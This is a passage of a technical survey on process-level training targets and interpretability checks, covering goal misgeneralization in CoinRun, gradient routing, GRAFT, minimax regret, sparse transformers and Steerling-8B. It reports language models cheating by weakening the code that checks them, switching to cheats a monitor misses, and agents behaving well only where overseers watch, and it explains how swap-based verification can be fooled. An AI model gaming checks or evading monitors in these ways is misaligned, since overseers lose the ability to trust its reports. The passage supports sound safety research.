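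Suppose that training could produce three networks. One always moves right. The other two move towards the position stored in an activation h, which is the end of the level in one network and the coin's position in the other. Interchange intervention training assigns the target algorithm's "coin position" variable to h. It takes a base level with 10 squares and the agent on square 8, and copies in h from a source level with 6 squares and the coin on the last one. In the target algorithm, the coin position is now 6, so the correct move is left.

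| Network | Training level | Swap | Test level: 10 squares, agent on 6, coin on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | Right | Right | Right |
| Heads for the end | Right | Left | Right |
| Heads for the coin | Right | Left | Left |
| *Correct move* | *Right* | *Left* | *Left* |

The swap rules out the network that always moves right, which the reward could not do because that network had a perfect score on ordinary levels. It also forces the network to head for whatever h encodes. But it cannot distinguish between the other two networks. The loss depends only on the values that h takes on the training levels, and c = e on all of them, so h has the same value in both networks on every training level. More swaps would not help, because both networks match the target algorithm on every possible pair of training levels and therefore pass the test for causal abstraction on those levels.

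The target thus determines how the network uses the variable, but not what the variable refers to in new situations, so naming it "coin position" does not make it track the coin. A probe trained to read the coin's position from h has the same weakness, because its labels would be equally correct for the position of the end of the level. In the honesty example, the target algorithm's variable for "the code is correct" could end up matched to an activation that represents "the engineer would approve".

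A designer could settle whether the target refers to the coin or the end of the level by adding levels with the coin elsewhere. But the reward already distinguishes the two in those levels, and in CoinRun a few such levels were enough without any process-level target. The target is more useful if it can create the missing case from ordinary levels. Suppose early activations describe each square separately. Copying the activations for the coin's square into square 4 of another level then produces a coin in the middle, which no training level contains. Typed swaps did this for the digits that point to other digits. For CoinRun, the copied activations would have to represent the coin but not the wall next to it, or the network could learn to head for walls.

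The designer could also ban the proxy by removing information about the end wall during training. This would stop a network from heading for the wall, but it could still learn to always move right, which requires no information about the level. The actor that walked through the permeable wall seems to have done this, so the ban might have changed little in the original experiment. Combining the ban with swaps would work in the example, because swaps exclude a network that always moves right.

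### Conditions for success

The example suggests three conditions under which a process-level target should prevent goal misgeneralization.

- The target has to name the goal. A target such as "jump if a monster is ahead" constrains how the network computes, but all three networks could satisfy it.
- Training examples or interventions have to include cases in which the goal and the proxy recommend different actions.
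- Nothing outside the target may drive behaviour in new situations.

A network can break the last condition even if h tracks the coin perfectly. Suppose it moves right when (h − p) + 10u is above zero, where u is an activation that is 0 whenever a coin lies by the end wall and 1 otherwise. In training, u is always 0, so every swap succeeds, including swaps of u. In the test level, the sum is (4 − 6) + 10 = 8, so the agent moves right, away from the coin. A strict bottleneck that lets only h and p reach the output would remove this path. The target must also apply to the part that chooses actions. Even if a designer had made the critic in CoinRun value the coin, the actor could still have learned to move right.

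Covering the right cases is probably the hardest condition for a system in wide use. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. Their example is an assistant that was trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life and learned that meetings should be in restaurants. To rule this out in advance, its designers would have had to think of a reason why someone might stop going to restaurants. They would still have to do so with a process-level target, which only gives them more ways to act on the idea once they have it.

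### Gradient routing with limited oversight

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing on a reinforcement learning agent. The agent has 32 steps and can move in four directions on a five-by-five grid. Reaching either of two randomly placed squares ends the episode: Diamond, which the designers want the agent to reach, or Ghost, which they don't.

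The designers often cannot see which of the two the agent reached. Each special square is under oversight with a fixed probability, such as 10%. If the agent ends on a square without oversight, the designers learn only that it reached one of the two. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it can learn to behave well only on those squares.

The agent's network contains two experts, D and G, and a gate that sets their shares:

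output = γ · D(s) + (1 − γ) · G(s)

Here s is the state of the grid and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training has four steps.

1. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching either square.
2. If the designers saw it reach Diamond, the episode updates D but not G, and also trains the gate to favour D.
3. If they saw it reach Ghost, the episode updates G but not D, and trains the gate to favour G.
4. If they could not see which square it reached, the episode updates everything in the ordinary way.

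After training, the designers set γ to 1, which switches off the Ghost expert. They never penalised Ghost, so the agent had nothing to gain by hiding its visits there.

Cloud and colleagues compared this with two other ways of using the same labels. Naive training gave −1 for reaching Ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching anything else. The resulting agent avoided Ghost under oversight but went to a nearby Ghost otherwise. Filtering meant training only on episodes with known outcomes. Below about 40% oversight, the filtered agent never learned the best route to Diamond, however long it trained. These episodes are not a fair sample, because the agent's choices affect which ones end under oversight.

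The routed agent did better than the other two at low levels of oversight. It performed usefully with 1% oversight, and with 5% it matched what the others achieved with six times as much. The gate and the routing were both necessary, because the experts did not specialise reliably without routing, and their specialisation faded during training if there was no gate.

Another comparison method had access to every outcome, which the designers would not have, but trained on only a random 10% of the episodes. It took three to four times as long to reach the routed agent's performance, and then overtook it. The routed agent almost never headed for Ghost, but it walked onto Ghost when that was on the shortest path to Diamond. Switching off the Ghost expert removed the attraction to Ghost without adding any tendency to avoid it.

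The experiment meets the three conditions fairly well. The labels identify the right square, some of them cover cases where the agent had a choice, and setting the gate to 1 leaves only one expert in control. But it isn't a case of goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the naive agent pursued Ghost, which training had rewarded it for reaching. The network was also tiny, with about 273,000 parameters.

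Cloud and colleagues expect problems in more realistic settings. They distinguish a capability, such as finding a route to a square, from a disposition, which determines whether the agent takes that route. Removing a harmful capability may also remove useful ones, since hackers and security researchers need many of the same skills. Removing only the disposition avoids this, but the agent's behavior then depends on the rest of the network in situations which that part never had to handle during training.

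### Routing in language models

Two years later, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models that learn to cheat. Its method, GRAFT, adds two groups of neurons to every layer of a finished model, one to keep and one to delete. Attempts that a monitor flags as cheating update only the neurons to be deleted, and all other attempts update both groups. Flagging does not change the reward, so fooling the monitor earns the model no extra reward.

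In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to combine given numbers into a target number. It also returned the code that checked its answer, so it could cheat by weakening the check. The monitor recognised only one form of cheating, which was to replace the check with one that always passes.

When the experimenters penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick and learned another: in about 26% of its attempts, it deleted the rule against using a number twice. This model would have looked honest to anyone relying on the monitor. With GRAFT, the model used the recognised trick in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never cheated once the experimenters had deleted the second group of neurons. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Inoculation prompting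 and preventative steering reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. A model with the same design but no routing still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so the extra neurons alone do not explain the result.

The forms of cheating that the monitor could not detect never became common during GRAFT training. Ward and colleagues think this is because the model was already getting reward from the recognised trick, so this test doesn't show that deletion removes cheating the monitor misses. Better evidence comes from six toy tasks with a model of 135 million parameters. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is and wrongly gets extra reward for using words like "actually", which the monitor detects, and "indeed", which it misses. In some of these tasks, the model kept using the unrecognised form throughout training, and deletion reduced that as well.

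Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. They labelled a fifth of the cheating sessions. When a prompt told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did. The original model cheated on about 30%, as did a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, most methods led to little cheating, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run.

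The method can fail under conditions similar to those above. If the monitored cheating has too little in common with the unmonitored cheating, deleting the neurons leaves the unmonitored cheating in place. The model may also cheat so consistently during training that it never practises the honest solution. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties were known to backfire, and their reinforcement-learning monitors had simple, fixed blind spots. It is still unknown how often penalties backfire in ordinary training.

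### Evidence about goals and evidence about new inputs

Many experiments with process-level targets show better performance on unfamiliar inputs, but most of them provide little evidence about goals. Networks trained with hints handled larger graphs, and interchange training helped networks handle new combinations of digits or of words in a command. The measured errors in these tasks are wrong answers or wrong actions, and the scores don't show a network competently pursuing a goal other than the intended one.

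The routing experiments concern what a system tries to achieve, but their rewards or training data favoured the unwanted behaviour. Concept ablation comes closer to the ambiguity in CoinRun, because its training data was consistent with both the intended behaviour and an unwanted one. Whether its results count as evidence about goals depends on how goals are defined. Shah and colleagues would include even an image classifier that detects snow instead of wolves.

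None of these studies applied a process-level target to an agent in CoinRun or a similar game, where the reward is correct and only the training situations are ambiguous. The largest model in the routing experiments had 32 billion parameters, and no published result appears to show that a process-level target has prevented goal misgeneralization in a frontier model. Goal misgeneralization is also easier to illustrate with small agents, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment as its example.

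### Changing the training levels instead

Since a few levels with a moved coin solved the original problem, a natural alternative is to search for such levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) does this without specifying anything about the network's internal computation. The paper defines a distinguishing level as one where an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly on the true goal.

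Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels, so levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy can have little effect when they are rare. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in one of every 1,000 levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. If training usually stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well produce this agent.

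The alternative uses regret, the gap between the best achievable reward on a level and what the agent gets:

regret(agent, level) = best possible reward − agent's reward

An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret for the agent to train on. If the agent goes to the corner, the adversary would pick levels with the cheese elsewhere, where regret can be as high as 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method works in the ideal case. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere. If training reduces the worst-case regret to 0.01, the average regret over any mix of the same levels is also at most 0.01, because an average cannot exceed the maximum.

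The experiments used three grid worlds: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. Ordinary training needed about 1% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal with cheese on a dish, and about 10% in the other two worlds. With cheese in a corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at much lower shares. The strongest method edits levels to produce similar ones and was given the exact regret. It learned the right goal in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

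The exact regret is rarely available in real training. A practical estimate compares the agent's current reward with the highest reward it has achieved on the level. In the keys and chests environment, where the agent seldom earns high rewards by luck, this estimate made the strongest method perform worse than ordinary training. The methods also need a source of distinguishing levels. When the original mix contained none, only edits that could create them prevented misgeneralization.

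Minimax regret requires less of the designer than a process-level target does, because the designer doesn't have to know the proxy or identify any activation. But it needs a simulator or some other way to train on the distinguishing levels, and a reward that is correct on those levels. The Diamond and Ghost world doesn't meet the second requirement. Its reward treats an unobserved Ghost as a success, so an agent that heads for the Ghost has no regret for an adversary to find. Gradient routing could still help there because it used the few labels to decide where the network learned each behaviour. For CoinRun, moving the coin is much simpler than constraining the network. Process-level targets are more useful where nobody can train on the decisive cases, or where the reward in those cases cannot be trusted.

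## What process-level targets cost in capability

A developer who could use a process-level target to rule out an unintended goal still has to decide whether doing so is worth the loss in capability. That loss can take four forms.

- Someone has to write the target, which may also mean labelling data or choosing the activations that stand for each variable.
- Training may take more computation.
- The finished network may perform worse, because the target algorithm is worse than the one training would have found or because the constraint gets in the way of learning.
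- The finished network may be larger or slower to run.

The drawbacks vary by method. Hints need only one run through the network per example, but in some comparisons they lowered average scores. Interchange training doesn't slow the finished network, but each training step takes more compute. Compiling needs no training, although Sah's arithmetic circuit increases the host model's activations by 45% at every position.

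### Extra passes for intervention losses

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each example. Interchange training needs two of each, one for the source and one for the base, and computing the ordinary loss on the unaltered base adds a third. Strict interchange training updates the weights after each of its three corrections, so it cannot reuse earlier runs. It needs five runs in total, two to swap an assigned part, two to swap an unassigned part and one for the ordinary loss.

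| Training method | Forward passes per base input | Backward passes per base input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Interchange loss only | 2 | 2 |
| Interchange and ordinary loss | 3 | 3 |
| Strict interchange | 5 | 5 |

These are upper limits, because a run on the source can stop at the swap. If the swap comes after a fraction f of the layers, the interchange loss alone takes 1 + f times the compute of an ordinary step. The altered and unaltered runs on the base are identical up to the swap, so a trainer who stores the shared part needs 2f + 2(1 − f) = 2 times the ordinary compute for both losses, wherever the swap is. Compute also grows with the number of variables. Swapping k variables one at a time from the same source takes up to k + 2 runs, or 15 for a causal model with 13 variables, such as the one for blood glucose.

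A scaling law, which relates a model's loss to its training compute, gives a rough estimate of how much capability is lost by training with process-level targets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) found that the lowest loss ordinary language models could reach with training compute C was proportional to C^−0.060. If each training step takes three times as much compute, the same total compute covers a third as much training. The loss is then about 3^0.060 = 1.07 times as high, unless the interventions also help the model predict text.

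### Networks with most weights at zero

The best-measured case of a process-level target requiring much more compute comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. After every update they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about one in four activations at each point to be nonzero.

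To measure how readable the networks were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while the rest of the network stayed frozen at its average activations, then averaged the number of connections in these circuits across tasks. When a sparse and a dense network predicted Python code about equally well, the sparse network's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Disabling only the circuit ruined performance on the task, which is good evidence that the network depends on it.

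The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss on Python code. Widening the network improves this trade-off. If the total number of weights grows while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, the circuits get smaller and the loss falls, because each neuron has fewer connections and training has more freedom in placing them. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

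Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar capability, both to train and to run. Much of this is because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so the processor must either multiply mostly by zero or use the slower units. Gao and colleagues think the software and training methods could be improved, but they expect sparse networks never to be as efficient as dense ones. They therefore rule out building readable frontier models this way.

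Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse copy of a large model on one narrow subject, such as deception. In a small trial, they trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. Hybrid runs start in one network and finish in the other, and training pushes their outputs towards those of the dense network. This is an intervention loss whose target is another network, and it takes more compute as the network gets deeper. A four-layer transformer has eight places to switch, so using all of them takes eight partial runs in each direction, which add up to about four and a half full passes. Covering every mixture of sparse and dense steps would take 2⁸ = 256 runs, so they only use runs that switch once.

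Limiting which neurons are active may reduce capability much less than limiting the weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits active neurons in the feed-forward layers and reports that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, the company behind the scaling study, builds models whose outputs pass through a layer of concepts. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters that learns by filling in hidden words and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company described the model's performance as within range of models trained on two to seven times more data.

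The transformer's layers work as usual and end with a list of activations, h, at each position. In other models, h goes directly to a final step that scores every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 named concepts, and u is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The remainder, ε, is whatever these two sums don't capture. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position. The last step is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

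Suppose the word "goal" gets 3 points from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. Guide Labs counts both kinds of concept, so it would put their contribution at 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Steerling-8B averaged 87.6% before instruction tuning, the stage that trains a model to follow requests. The share from named concepts alone could be much lower.

Labelling the training text by hand would have been impossible, so Guide Labs automated it. Language models produced hundreds of millions of tags, software merged these into the list of concepts, and a smaller model then labelled about 11 billion pieces of text. In a blind test on a sample of concepts, people rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 for fit with the evidence, against 3.50 for names written by other people. Automation can evidently do most of the labour when the target is a list of topics, but a causal model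 would also have to specify how the topics affect each other.

The table gives average scores on two sets of standard tests, as Madsen and colleagues report them.

| Model | Seven tests, before instruction tuning | Six tests, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | – |
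| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Guide Labs claims that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average of these models, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That is about right for the first column, where the other six average 57.8%. In the second column, the other five average 45.4%, which puts Steerling-8B 26% behind. Its lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek in the first column comes entirely from two tests of mathematics, which Guide Labs emphasised late in training. Both models average higher than Steerling-8B on the other five tests.

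The models in these comparisons also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparisons can't show how much the concept layer itself reduces capability. The scaling study is a better test, because Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer on the same data, over a thousandfold range of compute. The layer's disadvantage shrank with scale. In models that predict one token at a time, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the best loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it, compared with about 11% and 15% in diffusion models.

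In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Guide Labs calls the concept layer's performance penalty a "fixed tax". Part of the improvement with size comes from the layer's shrinking share of the parameters. Because the list of concepts stays the same length, the layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Its large share raises the smallest models' losses and exaggerates how fast the larger ones improve. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, and a formula that accounts for it predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, slightly better than the actual 2.72. The study is fairly good evidence that the penalty does not grow over the range they tested, but there is no 8-billion-parameter model without the layer for a direct comparison.

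Measures of the layer itself also improved with scale. According to Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), larger models detected the named concepts more accurately and separated them better from the unnamed ones. With more training data, the concepts' effects on word choice matched their names more closely. Instruction tuning then undid some of this improvement, raising the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts from 1.55 to 2.86 (lower is better).

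Keeping the loss in capability small depends on letting predictions partly bypass the concepts. When Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder ε, so that every prediction had to go through the two groups of concepts, the model's capability fell so much that they kept ε. Image and text classifiers can show the same tradeoff. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), training the concepts independently of the answer made the concepts accurate but lowered accuracy on the task.

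*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is an outside test of whether Steerling-8B's concepts are useful for correcting its mistakes. Of 400 medical cases, 144 described a hazard that needed urgent attention, and the model recognised 51 of them. On the 200 cases written by doctors, the researchers then adjusted the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Their best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, which was not significantly different.

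Basu and colleagues' result doesn't measure how much capability a model loses by having the concept layer, but it bears on what a developer gains from the layer. The result applies to one difficult use of the model they tested in early 2026. Guide Labs itself found that the model responded poorly to changes in its concepts at the end of the main training run, and about a third of the concepts it tested never activated, however strongly the company pushed them. Later training on such changes improved the response.

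### Readable structure and specified algorithms

Neither project specified which algorithm its networks should use. Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections, and training determined which ones the network had. Guide Labs constrained only the last stage of its model, after the transformer has done most of the computation, and Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that this does not make the whole model understandable.

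One of the sparse networks had to predict whether a Python list needed one closing bracket or two. Its circuit detects opening brackets, averages them over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This algorithm is readable, but it doesn't count nesting depth correctly. In a long list, the other symbols dilute the average. Gao and colleagues used this to predict inputs on which the network would fail, and it did fail on them, as did dense networks of similar ability. Specifying a running count would have ruled this algorithm out.

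Weight-sparse transformers are still only partly readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds individual explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, which leaves many without one. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they studied closely.

Requiring a particular algorithm in addition to a readable structure cannot improve the best loss that is available. Let A be all the networks of a given size, R the readable ones among them, and S the readable ones that also follow the target algorithm. Since S is part of R and R is part of A,

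lowest loss in S ≥ lowest loss in R ≥ lowest loss in A

Requiring a specified algorithm in a readable form therefore reduces capability at least as much as requiring the readable form alone. But this compares the best network of each kind on the training task. Gradient descent may not find the best network, and a good target can lead it to a better one than it would have found without the target.

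A network also doesn't need individually readable weights to follow a specified algorithm. Interchange training accepts any encoding that has the right effects, so the network can stay dense, run at full speed and avoid the hundredfold penalty for sparse weights. A stronger target does take more labour to write and carries a greater risk of choosing a poor algorithm. Both problems are manageable for pointers and brackets, but not yet for everything a general language model does.

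### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives a general reason to expect built-in algorithms to fall behind. Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation, above all search and learning, end up far ahead of methods that rely on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually work as if the amount of computation available were fixed, in which case human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps at first, but over a slightly longer period much more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge can make the system harder to scale.

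One of Sutton's examples is chess. Many researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Sutton recalls that those researchers took the result badly and dismissed the winning approach as brute force.

A process-level target is human knowledge of this kind, and some of the evidence fits the argument well. Digit classifiers that a language model wrote without seeing any images were far less accurate than trained ones, and textbook algorithms often suit networks poorly. If the argument holds generally, the lost performance will grow with computing power, because unconstrained training will find better algorithms while the target stays the same.

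But the argument generalises from past cases, and it concerns methods that replaced learning with human knowledge across most of a task. A partial target leaves the model to learn most of the algorithm. For example, the causal model for the digit-pointer task doesn't specify how to recognise digits, which people are bad at writing down. Steerling-8B has a fixed list of named concepts, but it learns how to detect them and learns the unnamed ones without a list. Language models produced most of the named list, so a developer with more computation could make a longer one.

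Specifying the right structure has also improved performance, as in the digit-pointer task, the modular networks with assigned jobs, and the graph networks restricted to discrete states. In each case, the designers knew the right structure exactly, and ordinary training either lacked the decisive examples or failed to find it. Those conditions are common in small, well-understood tasks but rare in open-ended ones.

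More data can sometimes replace structure, as Sutton would expect. Data augmentation nearly matched interchange training on the digit task. On the sentence-comparison task, networks trained with augmentation gave the right answers but did not develop the intended structure. Sutton's argument is about performance, so a developer who wants that structure for inspection or control can't infer from it that more data and computation will produce it.

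## Checking that a network follows the specified algorithm

A developer who gives up some capability for a process-level target needs to know whether the trained network follows it. The usual evidence is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of matched swaps on which the network and the target algorithm give the same output. A network can score high for several reasons, only some of which involve following the algorithm.

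### What a sample of swaps can establish

Suppose that a tester draws 10,000 random pairs of base and source inputs, performs the swaps and finds no mismatch. If a fraction p of all swaps would fail, the chance of seeing no failure in n swaps is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

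If 10,000 randomly chosen swaps reveal no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. The test can still miss rarer failures. If only one swap in a million reveals a fault, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. One of the digit-pointer networks passed nearly all swaps between training grids but failed most swaps between test grids, and testing more swaps between training grids would not have revealed the problem.

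*Programmable Semantic Interventions* also points out that the score uses the target algorithm only to look up the right output after a swap, without checking the algorithm's variables or mechanisms. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a wrong description predicts the right output after every swap. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, but the description has it computing m = 3x and then z = (2/3)m + 3. If we copy m from a source with x = 6, the system returns 12 + 3 = 15, and the description also predicts 15, from 18 · 2/3 + 3.

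A tester could expose the error by comparing the two values of m, 12 and 18. But this works only if the designer has specified in advance that an activation of 12 stands for the value 12. Otherwise someone could multiply every activation by 1.5 and call the description correct.

### Directions that the network does not use

Researchers who study an ordinarily trained network don't know where it keeps a variable, so they search for it. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, freezes the network and uses gradient descent to find a direction v in the activations along which swaps have the predicted effect. Such a swap changes only the part of the activations that lies along v:

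h_new = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this search can succeed in a place where the network doesn't use the variable at all. Their smallest example has one input x and three activations:

h = (x, 0, x)  and  y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The network returns its input x, which reaches the output through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, although h₁ also holds x. The output would change if h₂ changed, but h₂ is always 0.

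The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). Swapping along v from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1 adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, so the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output because the swap moves information about x from h₁, which the output ignores, into h₂, which is normally idle. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, since the output changes just as it would if v carried x.

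They found a realistic case in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on the indirect object task. In this task, a sentence mentions two people, repeats one name and should end with the other. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to select the other name. The feed-forward step of layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute little. The table shows how far different swaps moved the model's preference from the right name towards the wrong one. A value of 100% would mean that the model had no preference on average.

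| What the swap copies | Feed-forward step of layer 8 | Full list of activations after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Copying a single direction within the feed-forward step moved the preference almost halfway to neutral, but copying the whole step slightly strengthened the right answer. If the step carried the position of the name, copying all of it should have had a large effect. Most of the single direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of it that has no influence on the output. The direction in the full list of activations kept nearly all of its effect, as one would expect of a variable that the model uses.

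Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, mainly arguing that a search can legitimately use activations that don't affect later steps, as summarised in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The direction in which a network stores a variable may differ from the directions the next step reads, so part of the stored direction may have no effect on that step. Makelov and colleagues accept a version of this for their own small example, where rotating the axes turns v into the direction that carries x, but they argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

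Given the reply, finding an ignored part is only weak evidence of an illusion. It is harder to explain why copying the whole feed-forward step had no such effect. One explanation is that the step contains two genuine signals that normally cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because, they argue, almost every feed-forward step between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

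### Several algorithms that fit one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that the algorithm behind a network's behaviour is not identifiable, meaning several different algorithms can pass the same tests.

Suppose a network holds three inputs a, b and c in separate activations and adds them all at once. One algorithm for this sum computes p = a + b and then p + c, and another computes q = b + c and then a + q. If we assign p to the activations for a and b, swapping in their values from a run on a′, b′ and c′ changes the output to a′ + b′ + c, as the first algorithm predicts. If we assign q to the activations for b and c, the same kind of swap gives a + b′ + c′, as the second algorithm predicts. Both algorithms pass every swap, although the network never computes either partial sum.

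This is a serious problem for someone trying to discover the network's algorithm. It is less serious for a designer who has already chosen an algorithm and wants to know whether it describes the network, because both descriptions are true at their level of detail. But if the designer wanted the network to compute a + b separately, perhaps so that a monitor could compare it with a limit, the score would wrongly suggest that it does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* therefore treats matching an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for following it.

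Sutter and colleagues proved a stronger result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). If the alignment map can be any reversible function, however complicated, it can match any neural network to any algorithm. The argument rests mainly on two assumptions:

- The network has different activations for different inputs, so the map can tell the inputs apart.
- The later layers can produce every possible answer from some set of activations.

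The map can then work as a lookup table. For every combination of base and source, it translates the swapped state into activations from which the later layers produce the algorithm's answer. Because the map itself implements the algorithm, even a network with random weights could pass the check if it met the assumptions.

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. A rotation, which turns the axes of the activations without stretching them, cannot encode a large lookup table. Linear maps are more general and can also stretch and skew the activations, but they are still far simpler than arbitrary functions. However, networks may encode some variables in ways that simple maps miss.

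### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues then showed that linear maps can also produce false matches. In their thought experiment, a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, so it follows "The man next to the counter" with "is". A direction n in the model controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They then add one neuron, g, which is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. Because g has no outgoing connections, the model behaves exactly as before.

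With the right map, a swap test will nevertheless report that the subject's gender determines the number of the verb. Let n be −1 for a singular subject, and let the verb be plural when n is above zero. Define two new coordinates:

z₁ = g  and  z₂ = n − g

This is a reversible linear map, since g = z₁ and n = z₁ + z₂. For "the man", g and n are both −1, so z₁ is −1 and z₂ is 0. For "the woman", z₁ is +1. If we copy z₁ from "the woman" to "the man" and keep z₂ at 0, n becomes 1 + 0 = 1, and the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are".

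The network contains no link between gender and number. The map creates one, because keeping n − g fixed while changing g forces n to change by the same amount. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It joins a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs by some property, to a steering direction, which changes the output, even though the two are unrelated in the model. In a real model, the discriminative direction may well be used for some other task.

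They prove that a linear map can always do this if the two directions are not parallel and

gap / spread > (max + threshold) / (2 · separation)

The quantities on the left are the smallest distance between any input's activations and the steering threshold, and the largest difference between inputs of the same class along the discriminative direction. On the right, "max" is the largest value that any input reaches along the steering direction, and "separation" is how far each class lies from zero along the discriminative direction. The map must amplify the difference between the classes enough to push the output over the threshold without amplifying the differences within a class that much. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

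Sutter and colleagues tested maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, each consisting of a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, such a map was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best such map made the intended verb form about 17 times as likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached about 12 times, so plain rotations are not always safe.

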